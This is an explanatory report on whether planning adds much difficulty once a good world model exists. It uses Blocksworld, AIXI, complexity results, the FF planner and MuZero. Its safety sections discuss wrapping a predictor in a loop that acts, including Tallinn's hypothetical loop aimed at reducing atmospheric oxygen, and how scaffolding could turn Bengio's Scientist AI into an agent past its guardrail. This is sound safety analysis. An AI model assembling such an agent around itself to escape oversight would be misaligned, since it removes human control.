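# Whether planning is cheap once a good world model exists

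## What the claim says and who has made it

A world model is anything that predicts what happens next, given a situation and a possible action. Examples include the rules of chess, which are exact, and a neural network that has learned from video how a cup slides when a robot arm pushes it, which is inexact. A planner is a procedure that uses such predictions to find actions that should reach a goal. People who build AI systems, or worry about them, disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in prediction and how much in planning. Some think nearly all of it lies in prediction, because once a good predictor exists, a short program can use it to predict where each option leads and take the best. Others think that choosing well among an enormous number of possible courses of action is itself a hard problem, and that even a perfect predictor leaves most of it unsolved.

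### A task with four blocks

Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research, is small enough to show every part of a planning problem. In this example, blocks A, B and D are on a table, and block C is on top of A. A robot hand that can hold one block at a time has to build a single tower with A on B, B on C and C on D.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In Blocksworld, the state is what each block rests on and what the hand holds. An action is a step that changes the state, and Blocksworld has four kinds of action.

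| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| put-down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table; the hand is empty |
| unstack x from y | x is on y with nothing on x; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; the top of y is free |
| stack x on y | the hand holds x; the top of y is free | x is on y; the hand is empty |

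Planning researchers write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description comes in two parts. The domain gives the kinds of action, each with its preconditions and effects. The problem gives the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Here is one action from the Blocksworld domain, followed by the four-block problem:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
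  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (handempty))))

(define (problem four-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects A B C D)
  (:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B) (ontable D)
         (clear B) (clear C) (clear D) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on A B) (on B C) (on C D))))
```

"Clear" means that nothing sits on the block and the hand is not holding it. An effect with "not" in front deletes a fact, and any fact not listed in the effects stays the same. Together, the preconditions and effects form an exact world model. To compute the next state, a program checks the preconditions, then deletes some facts and adds others. Classical planners such as Fast Downward and LAMA read these files and look for a plan. The shortest plan here has six actions: unstack C from A, stack C on D, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack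 A on B.

A rollout is one imagined run through the model, action by action. Search means generating many action sequences and comparing their rollouts. A policy maps a state directly to an action without looking ahead. For example, part of a policy could be "if the hand is empty and C is clear on top of A, unstack C." When a search uses a learned policy to decide which actions to examine first, researchers call it a policy prior.

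A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given state. A hand-written substitute would count how many of the three goal facts already hold, but such an estimate can mislead, as the four-block task shows. Stacking B on C immediately raises the count by one, since the goal includes B on C. But C is still on A, so the hand will have to take B off again before it can move C.

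### The simplest planner

Given a model and a way to score states, a complete planner fits in seven lines:

```
best = none
for each sequence of n actions:
    state = start
    for each action in the sequence:
        state = model(state, action)
    if score(state) beats the best so far: best = sequence
return best
```

With four possible actions at each of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences. Simulating each one from the start takes 5,120 calls to the model. Reusing the results for shared beginnings reduces that to 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364. If the model is as simple as the rules of Blocksworld, a laptop can make either number of calls in a fraction of a second.

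The four-block task is about this size. No state has more than four legal actions. Building the tower takes six steps, and there are only 764 legal six-step sequences from the starting state. Just one of them builds the tower, and the loop is certain to find it.

Nothing in the seven lines is specific to blocks. With another model and another score, the same program could in principle plan a car journey or a chess game. This makes the claim tempting, because all the knowledge seems to sit in the model. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Twenty steps with four options each make more than a trillion sequences, and complexity theory gives good reason to think that no shortcut removes this growth for every task.

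### Tallinn's question to Karnofsky

An early and unusually explicit version of the claim appears in a phone call and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was trying to judge the Singularity Institute, a small organisation working on the dangers of advanced AI that the programmer Jaan Tallinn supported. Karnofsky suggested that a computer able to calculate the consequences of different actions could simply report them, just as Google Maps proposes a route without driving the car. He called this imagined system a Google Maps AGI (artificial general intelligence).

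On 18 May 2011 he wrote it out as code. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable an outcome is. It then runs a prediction function on every possible action and reports the action with the highest utility. He wrote that only the prediction function would need to do anything that the humans and computers of the day could not.

That is the claim in its simplest form. The difficulty could lie in the list of all possible actions, which the code takes as given. If an "action" is a single step, the list is short, but the program looks only one step ahead. If an action is a whole sequence of steps, the list has an entry for every possible sequence, and the program must call its most compute-intensive function once for each.

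Tallinn worried about what someone might attach to such a system. He had already warned of a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. On 25 May he asked whether Karnofsky would agree that it was "rather trivial" to add a main loop that uses the predictor to maximise an explicit utility function, and so turn the adviser into a system that acts.

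"Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky answered the next day. His reservation was that a loop that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. Neither man mentioned in those two emails how many options the loop would have to go through.

In June, Tallinn questioned the predictor itself. He pointed out that he and Karnofsky had defined the system as a general intelligence, so the prediction function was "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it. Karnofsky thought the function was a straightforward calculation that ran a human-like formula on better hardware. Tallinn's objection was about side effects, but it also applies to how much work planning takes, because a planner looks like a small addition when the predictor is defined to include everything difficult.

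A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the idea into a public argument for "tool" AI. As he describes them, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while the agent executes A. He thought almost all software allowed the calculation to be separated from the execution. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering possible actions and scoring them before executing any.

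By this definition, the tool already contains a planner. Google Maps compares routes and picks one, but it doesn't drive the car. Turning a predictor into an agent therefore takes two steps, first from predictor to planner and then from planner to agent. Karnofsky's essay shows only that the second step takes little work when a programmer can find where calculating ends and executing begins. This report is about the first step, which his essay takes for granted.

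Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, challenged that assumption using the Rubik's Cube as an example. He wrote that computer scientists needed thirty years of mathematics, newly invented code and a computer cluster to find solutions of twenty moves, and that nobody finds one using the native human planning algorithm. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI planner that beats humanity at such problems must be able to do original computer science. Eli, a later commenter, identified this inference as the crux and asked whether it was true.

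The example is a good one because the difficulty doesn't come from prediction. Anyone can state exactly what a quarter turn does to a cube, but a cube allows 18 different turns at each step, so there are about 10²⁵ sequences of twenty. Yudkowsky's account does conflate two tasks, however. The cluster was used to prove that twenty moves suffice from every position. An ordinary computer could quickly find a short solution for a single cube once researchers understood the structure of the puzzle. They still had to do that research after they had a perfect model of the cube.

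Karnofsky later partly changed his mind, for a different reason. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make an effective agent "much easier and faster" to build than an effective tool. He had also come to doubt that deep learning would allow the transparency he had counted on. A network trained this way may have no separate scoring step for a programmer to stop at. He did not drop the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

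### Gwern and Barak

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues on two grounds that tool AIs will lose out to agents. The economic argument is about speed. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, improving the algorithm cannot more than double the system's speed, so the owner always has a reason to remove the human. The human role shrank in a similar way in chess played by human-computer teams, where grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but ended up mainly preparing its openings.

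Gwern's other argument, which matters more for how much work planning takes, is that choosing actions is part of what makes a system good at prediction. A network can choose which parts of its input to use computation on, a learner can choose which examples to study next, and an experimenter who adapts a trial as results come in learns more from the same number of observations. Gwern also expects any sufficiently capable tool to contain search processes and planners of its own. If that is right, planning still takes work, but the builders have already done part of it in making the predictor.

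Gwern gives a short proof that agents can always match tools, because an agent can choose to only answer questions and so do whatever a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a horizon long enough for the gains from exploration to make up for the losses. Gwern doesn't quantify in the proof how much data or time this takes, but grants elsewhere in the essay that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

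*GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Boaz Barak, 2023) starts from a point close to that concession. Barak, a computer scientist, observes that developers spend the vast majority of a GPT model's computing budget on one static task, continuing a sequence given its beginning. He argues that this produces a generic problem-solver with no goals of its own, comparable to a forklift. A person driving a forklift can out-lift a champion strongwoman, and the strength belongs to the person and the machine together. Similarly, a human or an AI agent can use the model's intelligence for its own ends, and a developer can make the AI agent out of the model itself by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a well-written prompt. Barak concludes that if many agents can use the same model, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant actor.

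Barak wrote in May 2023, before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length, so his division of the budget describes the models of that time. It also covers only training, and planning can take a small share of the training budget yet still require a lot of computation at every decision. His division also leaves open how well the borrowed intelligence plans. Early tests found that language models could describe the rules of Blocksworld and still produce plans that broke them.

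Gwern and Barak agree that it takes little to turn a predictor into an agent, but they disagree about where the competence comes from. Gwern reports having considered the danger of planners inside tools mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents so well. Barak thinks the same ability shows that the model can play an agent on request without being one. If passive data can supply nearly all of the competence, planning is a small addition, but if the best predictors have to choose and act in order to learn, planning is already part of them. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture, in which a planner optimises actions against a learned world model, keeps the two as separate components and leaves the resources each needs to be determined by experiment.

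### Scientist AI and the safety stake

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a powerful predictor with no planner attached. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) put it forward in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents. Its world model generates theories that explain the available observations and weights them by probability. Its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X. The system is meant to have no persistent goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation, and to output only probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add that training must never reward the Predictor for the downstream effects of its answers. Any agency goes into separate scaffolding code that people can audit, and the Predictor acts as a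 guardrail by estimating the harm a proposed action would do. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to assure whole systems, gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes deploying a software patch.

If planning takes little extra work, such a predictor can easily be turned into an agent, whatever its designers intended. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have external code carry out the answers, which is Tallinn's main loop. They propose having another instance of the Scientist AI block risky questions and answers, and add that technical measures need laws and treaties behind them. The formal argument that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 covers the Predictor's own misalignment but leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds built on it out of scope. How much protection the guarantee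 offers therefore depends partly on how much work the scaffold takes. If it takes an afternoon, safety depends on controlling who can query the predictor and how often, whereas if it takes a research programme or a data centre, outsiders have more time to notice and fewer people to watch. The guardrail has one advantage over an attacker's planner, since it only has to examine a proposed plan rather than find one.

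### Four meanings of "cheap"

Much of the disagreement so far comes from people considering different requirements of planning. Tallinn's "trivial" refers to the code and engineering needed to turn a predictor into a planner. Barak's division of computing resources concerns the further data and training that planning needs once the world model exists. Yudkowsky's cube example concerns the computation needed for each decision or plan, and the research needed to reduce it. A fourth requirement, which these exchanges hardly mention, is how much more accurate a world model must be to support planning than to predict well on ordinary data.

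A system can be "cheap" in one of these senses but not in another. The seven-line planner takes almost no work to build and no training, but at twenty steps it already needs too much compute to run on any but the fastest models. Builders can reduce the search by training a network first, perhaps on a great many solved tasks. If a policy prior reliably rules out two of the four actions at every step, the five-step search shrinks from 1,024 sequences to 32. If a value function can evaluate a position after two steps as well as the full rollout would after five, 16 sequences are enough. In the extreme case, all the work moves into training, and the resulting policy selects actions immediately without searching.

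The demand on the model is the easiest of the four to overlook, because ordinary tests of prediction do not measure it. Part of the demand arises because errors accumulate over a rollout. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a six-step rollout is entirely correct about 94 per cent of the time and a fifty-step rollout about 60 per cent.

The other part comes from search itself, as the four-block example shows. A learned model's only fault might be predicting that the hand can lift a block with others on top and carry the whole pile. If the training data contain only legal moves, nobody in them lifts a covered block, so the model predicts every move perfectly. A planner searching with this model finds four six-step plans that build the tower, including one that stacks B on C and then carries both over to D. Only one of the four works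 with real blocks, so a planner that picks among them at random will fail three times in four.

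## Planning when the rules are known exactly

A plan made with a faulty model can fail because a prediction was wrong. With a perfect model, any remaining difficulty must come from planning, so this case is a fair test of the claim that planning adds little difficulty once a good world model exists. Theorists have studied it with an idealised agent that has unlimited computing power and with puzzles whose rules fit on a page.

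### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. It tries to collect as much reward as possible up to a final step m. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the theory, presents AIXI as an extension of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, to an agent that has to make decisions. Both parts are visible in the equation for the action at step k, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains in plain terms:

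```
a_k = argmax  Σ   ...  max  Σ   (r_k + ... + r_m)   Σ  2^(-length(q))
       a_k   e_k       a_m e_m                      q
      |--------------- planning ----------------|   |- prediction --|
```

The part on the right is used for prediction. It sums over every computer program q that takes the actions a_1 to a_m as input and outputs exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m. Each program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. The sum is the weight AIXI gives to that course of events.

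The part on the left is the planning calculation, called expectimax. It starts at the last step. For every possible history up to that point, it averages the total reward over the percepts that might follow each action, using the predictor's weights, and keeps the highest average. It then does the same one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

Expectimax alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over percepts because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and is equally likely to show heads or tails. The agent can first lift the cup or wait, and then it names a face and earns 1 if it is right. Any fixed sequence, such as "lift, then say heads", earns 0.5 on average. But an agent that has lifted the cup can name the face it sees, so lifting is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. An agent using expectimax therefore lifts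 the cup without needing a separate rule about gathering information.

The alternation also makes the tree of possibilities much larger. With 4 actions and 10 possible percepts, every step multiplies the number of branches by 40, so ten steps give 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶. A computer that examined a billion branches per second would need four months for a single decision. An eleventh step would increase that to thirteen years. In a world without chance, four actions would give only about a million ten-step sequences.

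Like the seven-line planner, expectimax is short to write and needs no training, but it takes far too long to run.

### Whether prediction or planning is incomputable

Counting the branches assumes the probabilities are known, but no computer can calculate AIXI's probabilities exactly. Some programs run forever without producing output, and no general test can distinguish them from programs that are just slow. Logicians rank such problems by how far they are beyond ordinary computation. A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any desired precision and then stop. It is limit computable if a program can make a series of guesses that converges on the right value, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Anything harder requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops.

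Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, showed that Solomonoff prediction is limit computable but not computable. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to a total whenever that program outputs the data seen so far, so the total only rises towards the true value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such totals, and that ratio can rise or fall as they grow. If a program could compute the predictions, a second program could use it to generate a sequence in which every bit is the one the predictions make less likely. The predictions would then stay wrong on a sequence generated by a program, which is impossible because Solomonoff induction provably learns every such sequence.

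*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as limit computable too, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that the standard version with an infinite horizon is not, for two reasons. First, if two actions differ in value, calculating both values more and more precisely will eventually reveal the better action, but if the values are equal, no amount of calculation will prove it. Second, the standard definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. In one of their examples, an action that earns a reward of 1 just before the world ends ranks below an action that earns almost nothing in a world that continues.

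Both problems can be fixed. An agent does not have to detect ties if it accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best, and a revised value function counts every reward, whether or not the world continues. The following results are for an infinite horizon.

| Planning task | Exact optimum | Within ε of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| A known, computable world | limit computable | computable |
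| AIXI with the revised value function | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI as first defined | at most two levels above limit computable | at most one level above limit computable |

With the revised value function, near-optimal AIXI is at the same level of incomputability as Solomonoff prediction. All of the near-optimal agent's incomputability comes from prediction, because near-optimal planning is computable when the world is known and computable. Rewards count for less the further in the future they are, so a program can ignore everything beyond some horizon and expand the finite tree that is left.

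This is weaker support than it seems for the claim that planning is the small part, because computability theory ignores time. By its standards, a tree that takes thirteen years to expand is no harder than adding two numbers. Leike and Hutter begin by observing that chess and Go become trivial with infinite computation, because expanding the whole game tree solves them.

### Replacing the tree with samples or habits

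A practical version of AIXI has to replace both halves of the equation, prediction and planning. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes one such agent, MC-AIXI-CTW. It predicts with context-tree weighting (CTW), which considers only predictors that use at most the D most recent bits and gives less weight to the more complicated ones. A recursive formula averages over all of these predictors at once. The tree that stores the statistics grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps taken, and in practice it stays far smaller than the 2ᴰ nodes of a full tree. For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some futures instead of expanding them all. Unlike AIXI, the agent cannot learn a pattern that depends on anything further back than D bits.

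Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes only the planning. It predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through all future action sequences (*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, 2025). The agent has one model of the environment and another of itself, which it learns from its past actions. It values each available action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as the self-model predicts, then takes the one with the highest value. It therefore maximizes only over the present action. The value of everything after that is an average, which random rollouts can estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls this an extreme case in which the interplay of the two models replaces planning entirely.

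Self-AIXI moves computation from each decision into learning, but its guarantees are weaker. Catt and colleagues argued that it converges to AIXI as time goes to infinity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that this requires the agent's own policy to be among the policies that the self-model considers, which is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the self-model. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the original proof also relied on unjustified assumptions. That paper has the agent pick a random action a small fraction of the time, so that it tries actions its habits would never lead it to. With this change, the paper proves that the agent's behaviour comes within a small margin of optimal in the long run.

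### Sparse sampling

The 10¹⁶ branches in the AIXI example came from both the four actions and the ten percepts. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) proves that the computation planning takes need not depend on the number of possible outcomes. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The paper's planner uses a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state.

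From the current state, the planner tries each of the k available actions C times, then repeats this from every resulting state to a depth of H steps. It assigns the states at the bottom a value of zero. Then it works back up the tree, averaging over the C samples for each action and keeping the best action at each state. This is expectimax again, but with a sample of the possible outcomes instead of all of them.

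The planner makes on the order of (kC)ᴴ calls to the simulator, regardless of the number of states. If an action has a million possible results, a small sample misses most of them but can still give a good estimate of their average value, just as a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. With 4 actions (k), 3 samples of each (C) and 10 steps (H), the tree has about 62 billion branches at the bottom instead of 10¹⁶, and it would be the same size with a billion possible percepts.

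Three samples are too few for a guarantee, however, and getting one takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose that rewards are at most 1 per step and that each further step into the future counts for 10 per cent less, so the total cannot exceed 10. With four actions available, the theorem's formulas require a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action to guarantee a result within 1 of the best, which makes roughly 10⁸⁹⁷ calls. The formulas are conservative, and Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. One of them, taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, reduces the running time to its square root, which is still impractical here.

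The exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case for any planner that can only query the simulator. They prove this with a world shaped like a tree. At every step the agent goes left or right, and after H steps it reaches one of 2ᴴ leaves. Only one leaf, chosen at random, carries a reward. The simulator is exact and the outcome of each move is certain, but the planner can find the reward only by trying leaves. With 30 steps there are about a billion leaves, and on average the planner will have to try half of them.

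This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a perfect predictor makes planning easy, but it holds only if the planner cannot look inside the simulator. Someone who could read the simulator's code might see at once which leaf holds the reward.

### Reading the rules

A PDDL file lists every precondition and effect. PDDL builds on STRIPS, a notation from 1971, and the four Blocksworld actions are all STRIPS actions. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that, even when every precondition and effect is known, deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete.

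PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. PSPACE includes all of NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. As Bylander notes, nobody had proved that PSPACE problems need more than polynomial time, but complexity theorists generally assume they do.

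The first half of the proof shows that planning needs little memory, even though a plan can be exponentially long. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes more than a million moves. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from state S to state T, a program can try every possible halfway state M. For each one, it checks whether a plan of N/2 steps leads from S to M and another from M to T. It checks each half the same way, halving again until it reaches single steps. At any moment it has to store only one halfway state for each level of halving.

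This method uses little memory but can take a very long time, as the four-block task shows. The task has 25 possible facts, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty", so a state takes 25 bits to write down. These facts have about 33 million combinations, although only 125 can arise from the starting state. Twenty-five halvings are enough for the longest plan that could be necessary, and storing the halfway states takes 625 bits. In the worst case, though, the program would check more than 10¹⁹⁵ single steps. The method is useful as a proof about memory but impractical for planning.

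The second half of the proof shows that a STRIPS planner could solve every other problem in PSPACE. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and any computation that uses limited memory can run on one with a fixed number of squares. Bylander turned each rule of the machine into planning actions. A fact might be "square 7 holds a 1" or "the head is on square 7 in mode 3", and an action changes those facts as the machine would. The goal is for the machine to accept its input. A plan exists exactly when the machine would accept, so a planner that always answered quickly could also quickly predict whether any such machine accepts its input.

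Planning remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) reports that this also holds for two preconditions and one effect, contrary to a conjecture of Bylander's, and that the case of one precondition and one effect is still open. Planning does become easy, however, if no action requires a fact to be false or makes one false, because then no action can interfere with the rest of the plan. Bylander concluded that the results were "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", that is, for planners designed to work on any task.

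The puzzle game Sokoban gives the same result. A warehouse worker moves boxes through a maze onto storage squares, and can push but never pull them. The rules take only a few lines of code. Dorit Dor and Uri Zwick showed in 1995 that the puzzle is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, according to *Pushing Blocks*. Two years later, in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, Culberson built levels that imitate a Turing machine with a finite tape. The worker can put all the boxes away only if the machine accepts its input, and the number of pushes depends on how long the machine runs. Such a machine can run for exponentially many steps on a short tape, so some fairly small levels have only enormously long solutions.

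### Some plan or the shortest plan

Hardness results of this kind mean that no method is fast on every task in a family. Blocksworld is a much easier family. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, showed that if any plan will do, one can be found almost immediately by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, and the time needed to write the plan grows in proportion to the size of the task.

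In the four-block task, only C has to come down, after which the method builds the tower:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up C.
4. Stack C on D.
5. Pick up B.
6. Stack B on C.
7. Pick up A.
8. Stack A on B.

That is eight actions, two more than the shortest plan, and the method never compares alternatives. It would work just as well with a hundred blocks, while the seven-line planner would be useless with far fewer.

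Putting C on the table only to pick it up again is wasteful. Gupta and Nau avoid most such waste with a simple rule. Whenever a block can go straight to its final position, they move it there. Otherwise, if a block has to move and the goal does not place it on another block, they put it on the table. On the four-block task, this rule finds the shortest plan. It also avoids the trap of stacking B on C too early, because C is not yet in its final position. Planning researchers had long used a three-block version of that trap, known as Sussman's anomaly, to illustrate why planning is difficult, but Gupta and Nau showed that it is not what makes Blocksworld hard.

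The hard part of finding a shortest plan in Blocksworld is resolving deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. A and D are each in the other's way, so one of them has to go on the table first, and here it makes no difference which. In a large task, many deadlocks can overlap, and moving one well-chosen block to the table may resolve several. Choosing the smallest set of blocks that resolves all of them is as hard as an NP-complete graph problem, which is to remove as few arrows as possible so that no loops remain. Finding a shortest plan is therefore NP-hard. A planner that picks a block at random in each deadlock still finishes in polynomial time, and its plan has at most twice as many moves as necessary.

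*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* shows the same contrast in many other standard planning domains, where deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time but deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is NP-complete. Small changes to the rules can also make it hard to produce any plan at all. Gupta and Nau found that when the table in the blocks world has limited room and the blocks come in different sizes, even the shortest plan for some tasks is exponentially long.

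How much computation planning takes therefore depends partly on how good the plan has to be. The unstack-everything method also moves work from running the method to designing it, because somebody had to notice that the table has room for every block and that a tower can always be taken apart. Both facts follow from the rules, but neither is written in the PDDL file.

### How classical planners find plans quickly

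The usual reply to the complexity results is that worst cases are not typical. A Sokoban level that imitates a Turing machine is very unusual, and a delivery company's routes do not encode hard problems in logic. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) observes that many planning systems succeed in practice despite Bylander's theorem, and reports his explanation that people tailor their analysis and algorithms to each domain.

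Since then, general-purpose planners have become fast as well. Such a planner receives a PDDL file it has never seen and has to work out for itself where to search. Most use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. The influential one comes from FF, a planner that outperformed all other fully automatic systems at the international planning competition in 2000. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes how it works. FF simplifies the task by assuming that actions never make anything false, which means ignoring every PDDL effect with "not" in front (the "delete list"). It then finds a plan for the simplified task and uses the number of actions in that plan as the estimate.

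In the simplified Blocksworld, after the hand lifts C off A, C is still on A, and the hand is still empty although it holds C. Such a world is impossible, but planning in it is easy because facts only accumulate. FF can list the facts that are true at the start, then those reachable after one round of actions, and so on until all the goal facts appear. It then works backwards from the goal, selecting an action for each fact it needs. Actions never conflict, so FF never has to revise a choice, and the whole calculation takes polynomial time.

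On the four-block task, the shortest simplified plan from the start has six actions, which happens to be the exact number needed. Two actions later, this estimate distinguishes a good start from stacking B on C too early, which counting goal facts cannot do.

| After two actions | Goal facts that hold | FF-style estimate | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is on D | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B is on C, which is still on A | 1 | 5 | 8 |

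The estimate for the second state is too low because B remains on C in the simplified task, even after the hand has taken it off. But the estimate still guides the search toward the goal, which is almost all a search needs from it.

FF uses a search method called enforced hill-climbing. From the current state, it looks one step ahead, then two, then three, until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It moves there permanently and starts again. In the four-block task, unstacking C lowers the estimate from 6 to 5, and from there the estimate can fall by one with every action until the tower is complete. Picking up B first also lowers the estimate to 5. If the search takes that route, it then has to look three steps ahead to find an improvement, and the final plan has eight actions. Neither route requires FF to go through the 764 legal six-step sequences.

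The simplified task can also show that a state is a dead end. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that if the simplified task has no solution from a given state, the real task has none either, so the planner can discard that state. The first actions of the simplified plan also suggest which real actions to try first, an idea that *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) adopts as "preferred operators". According to *The LAMA Planner* (2014), LAMA, which in 2008 won the competition's main track for planners that need not find the best plan, combines FF's estimate with landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must hold at some point in every plan, such as the hand holding C in the four-block task.

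These planners use two world models at once. The exact rules determine which states the planner can reach, so every plan it returns is valid. The simplified rules are false, but they only guide the search. Their errors do no harm as long as they rank the better options higher, and planning with them takes far less computation than planning with the exact rules.

In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2011) analysed mathematically how often the false model gives good guidance in 30 standard domains. He assumed an ideal estimate, the length of the shortest simplified plan. In 24 of the domains, a search can never reach a dead end that the estimate fails to recognise. In 17 of those, it can always escape from a local minimum, a region where every neighbouring state looks worse, within a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the task. In 12 of those 17, the same is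 true of flat regions, where all states look equally good. For these 12 domains, enforced hill-climbing with the ideal estimate takes polynomial time, not counting the time to compute the estimate. Computing it is NP-hard, but Hoffmann's experiments indicated that FF's quick approximation keeps most of its good properties in many domains.

The failures also have a recognisable cause. In Mystery, one of the 30 domains, trucks burn fuel that can't be replaced. Actions in the simplified problem never make anything false, so fuel never runs out, and the simplified plan can look good even when the trucks are already stranded.

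The reply about typical cases is right about these benchmarks and explains why they are easy, but it is less clear whether they are typical of other planning problems. Hoffmann and Nebel write that almost none of the benchmarks is particularly hard, and that in nearly all of them a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time. They also acknowledge that they developed FF by observing examples from eight of these domains, which biased the system towards them. Nobody collected the benchmarks as a representative sample of planning problems, and researchers have little reason to keep a benchmark that no planner can solve.

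These planners also took a long time to become fast. Nearly thirty years passed between STRIPS and FF, and researchers had exact models of their test problems throughout, as with the Rubik's Cube in Yudkowsky's example. Once the work was done, though, anyone could apply the result to a new domain by writing a PDDL file, so building a planner for any task that resembles the benchmarks took almost no further work.

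FF can ignore delete lists only because a PDDL file spells them out. A video game emulator or a neural network that only returns the next state has no such list, so a planner that relies on one is close to the hidden leaf case. It needs another source of estimates, which in practice has usually been a value function trained on a great deal of experience.

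## MuZero: planning inside a model it learned itself

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, isn't given the rules of the games it plays. It learns a world model from its own play, together with a policy prior and a value function that guide its search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported that it matched the strongest earlier program in Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games. One short search procedure worked in all sixty games. Whether this supports the view that planning is a small addition to a good predictor depends on what the search contributed and what it relied on.

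### From AlphaZero to MuZero

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the exact rules of its games. Its neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each move (the policy prior) and a value for the position. A tree search used both to choose a move. The search used the rules to determine which moves were legal, what position each move led to and when the game was over.

MuZero replaces the rules with three learned functions:

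- The representation function h turns recent observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Go the observations are the last eight board positions, and in Atari they are the last 32 frames of the screen and the actions taken.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior and a value.

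Imagining two actions ahead looks like this:

```
s0     = h(observations)
r1, s1 = g(s0, a1)
r2, s2 = g(s1, a2)
p2, v2 = f(s2)
```

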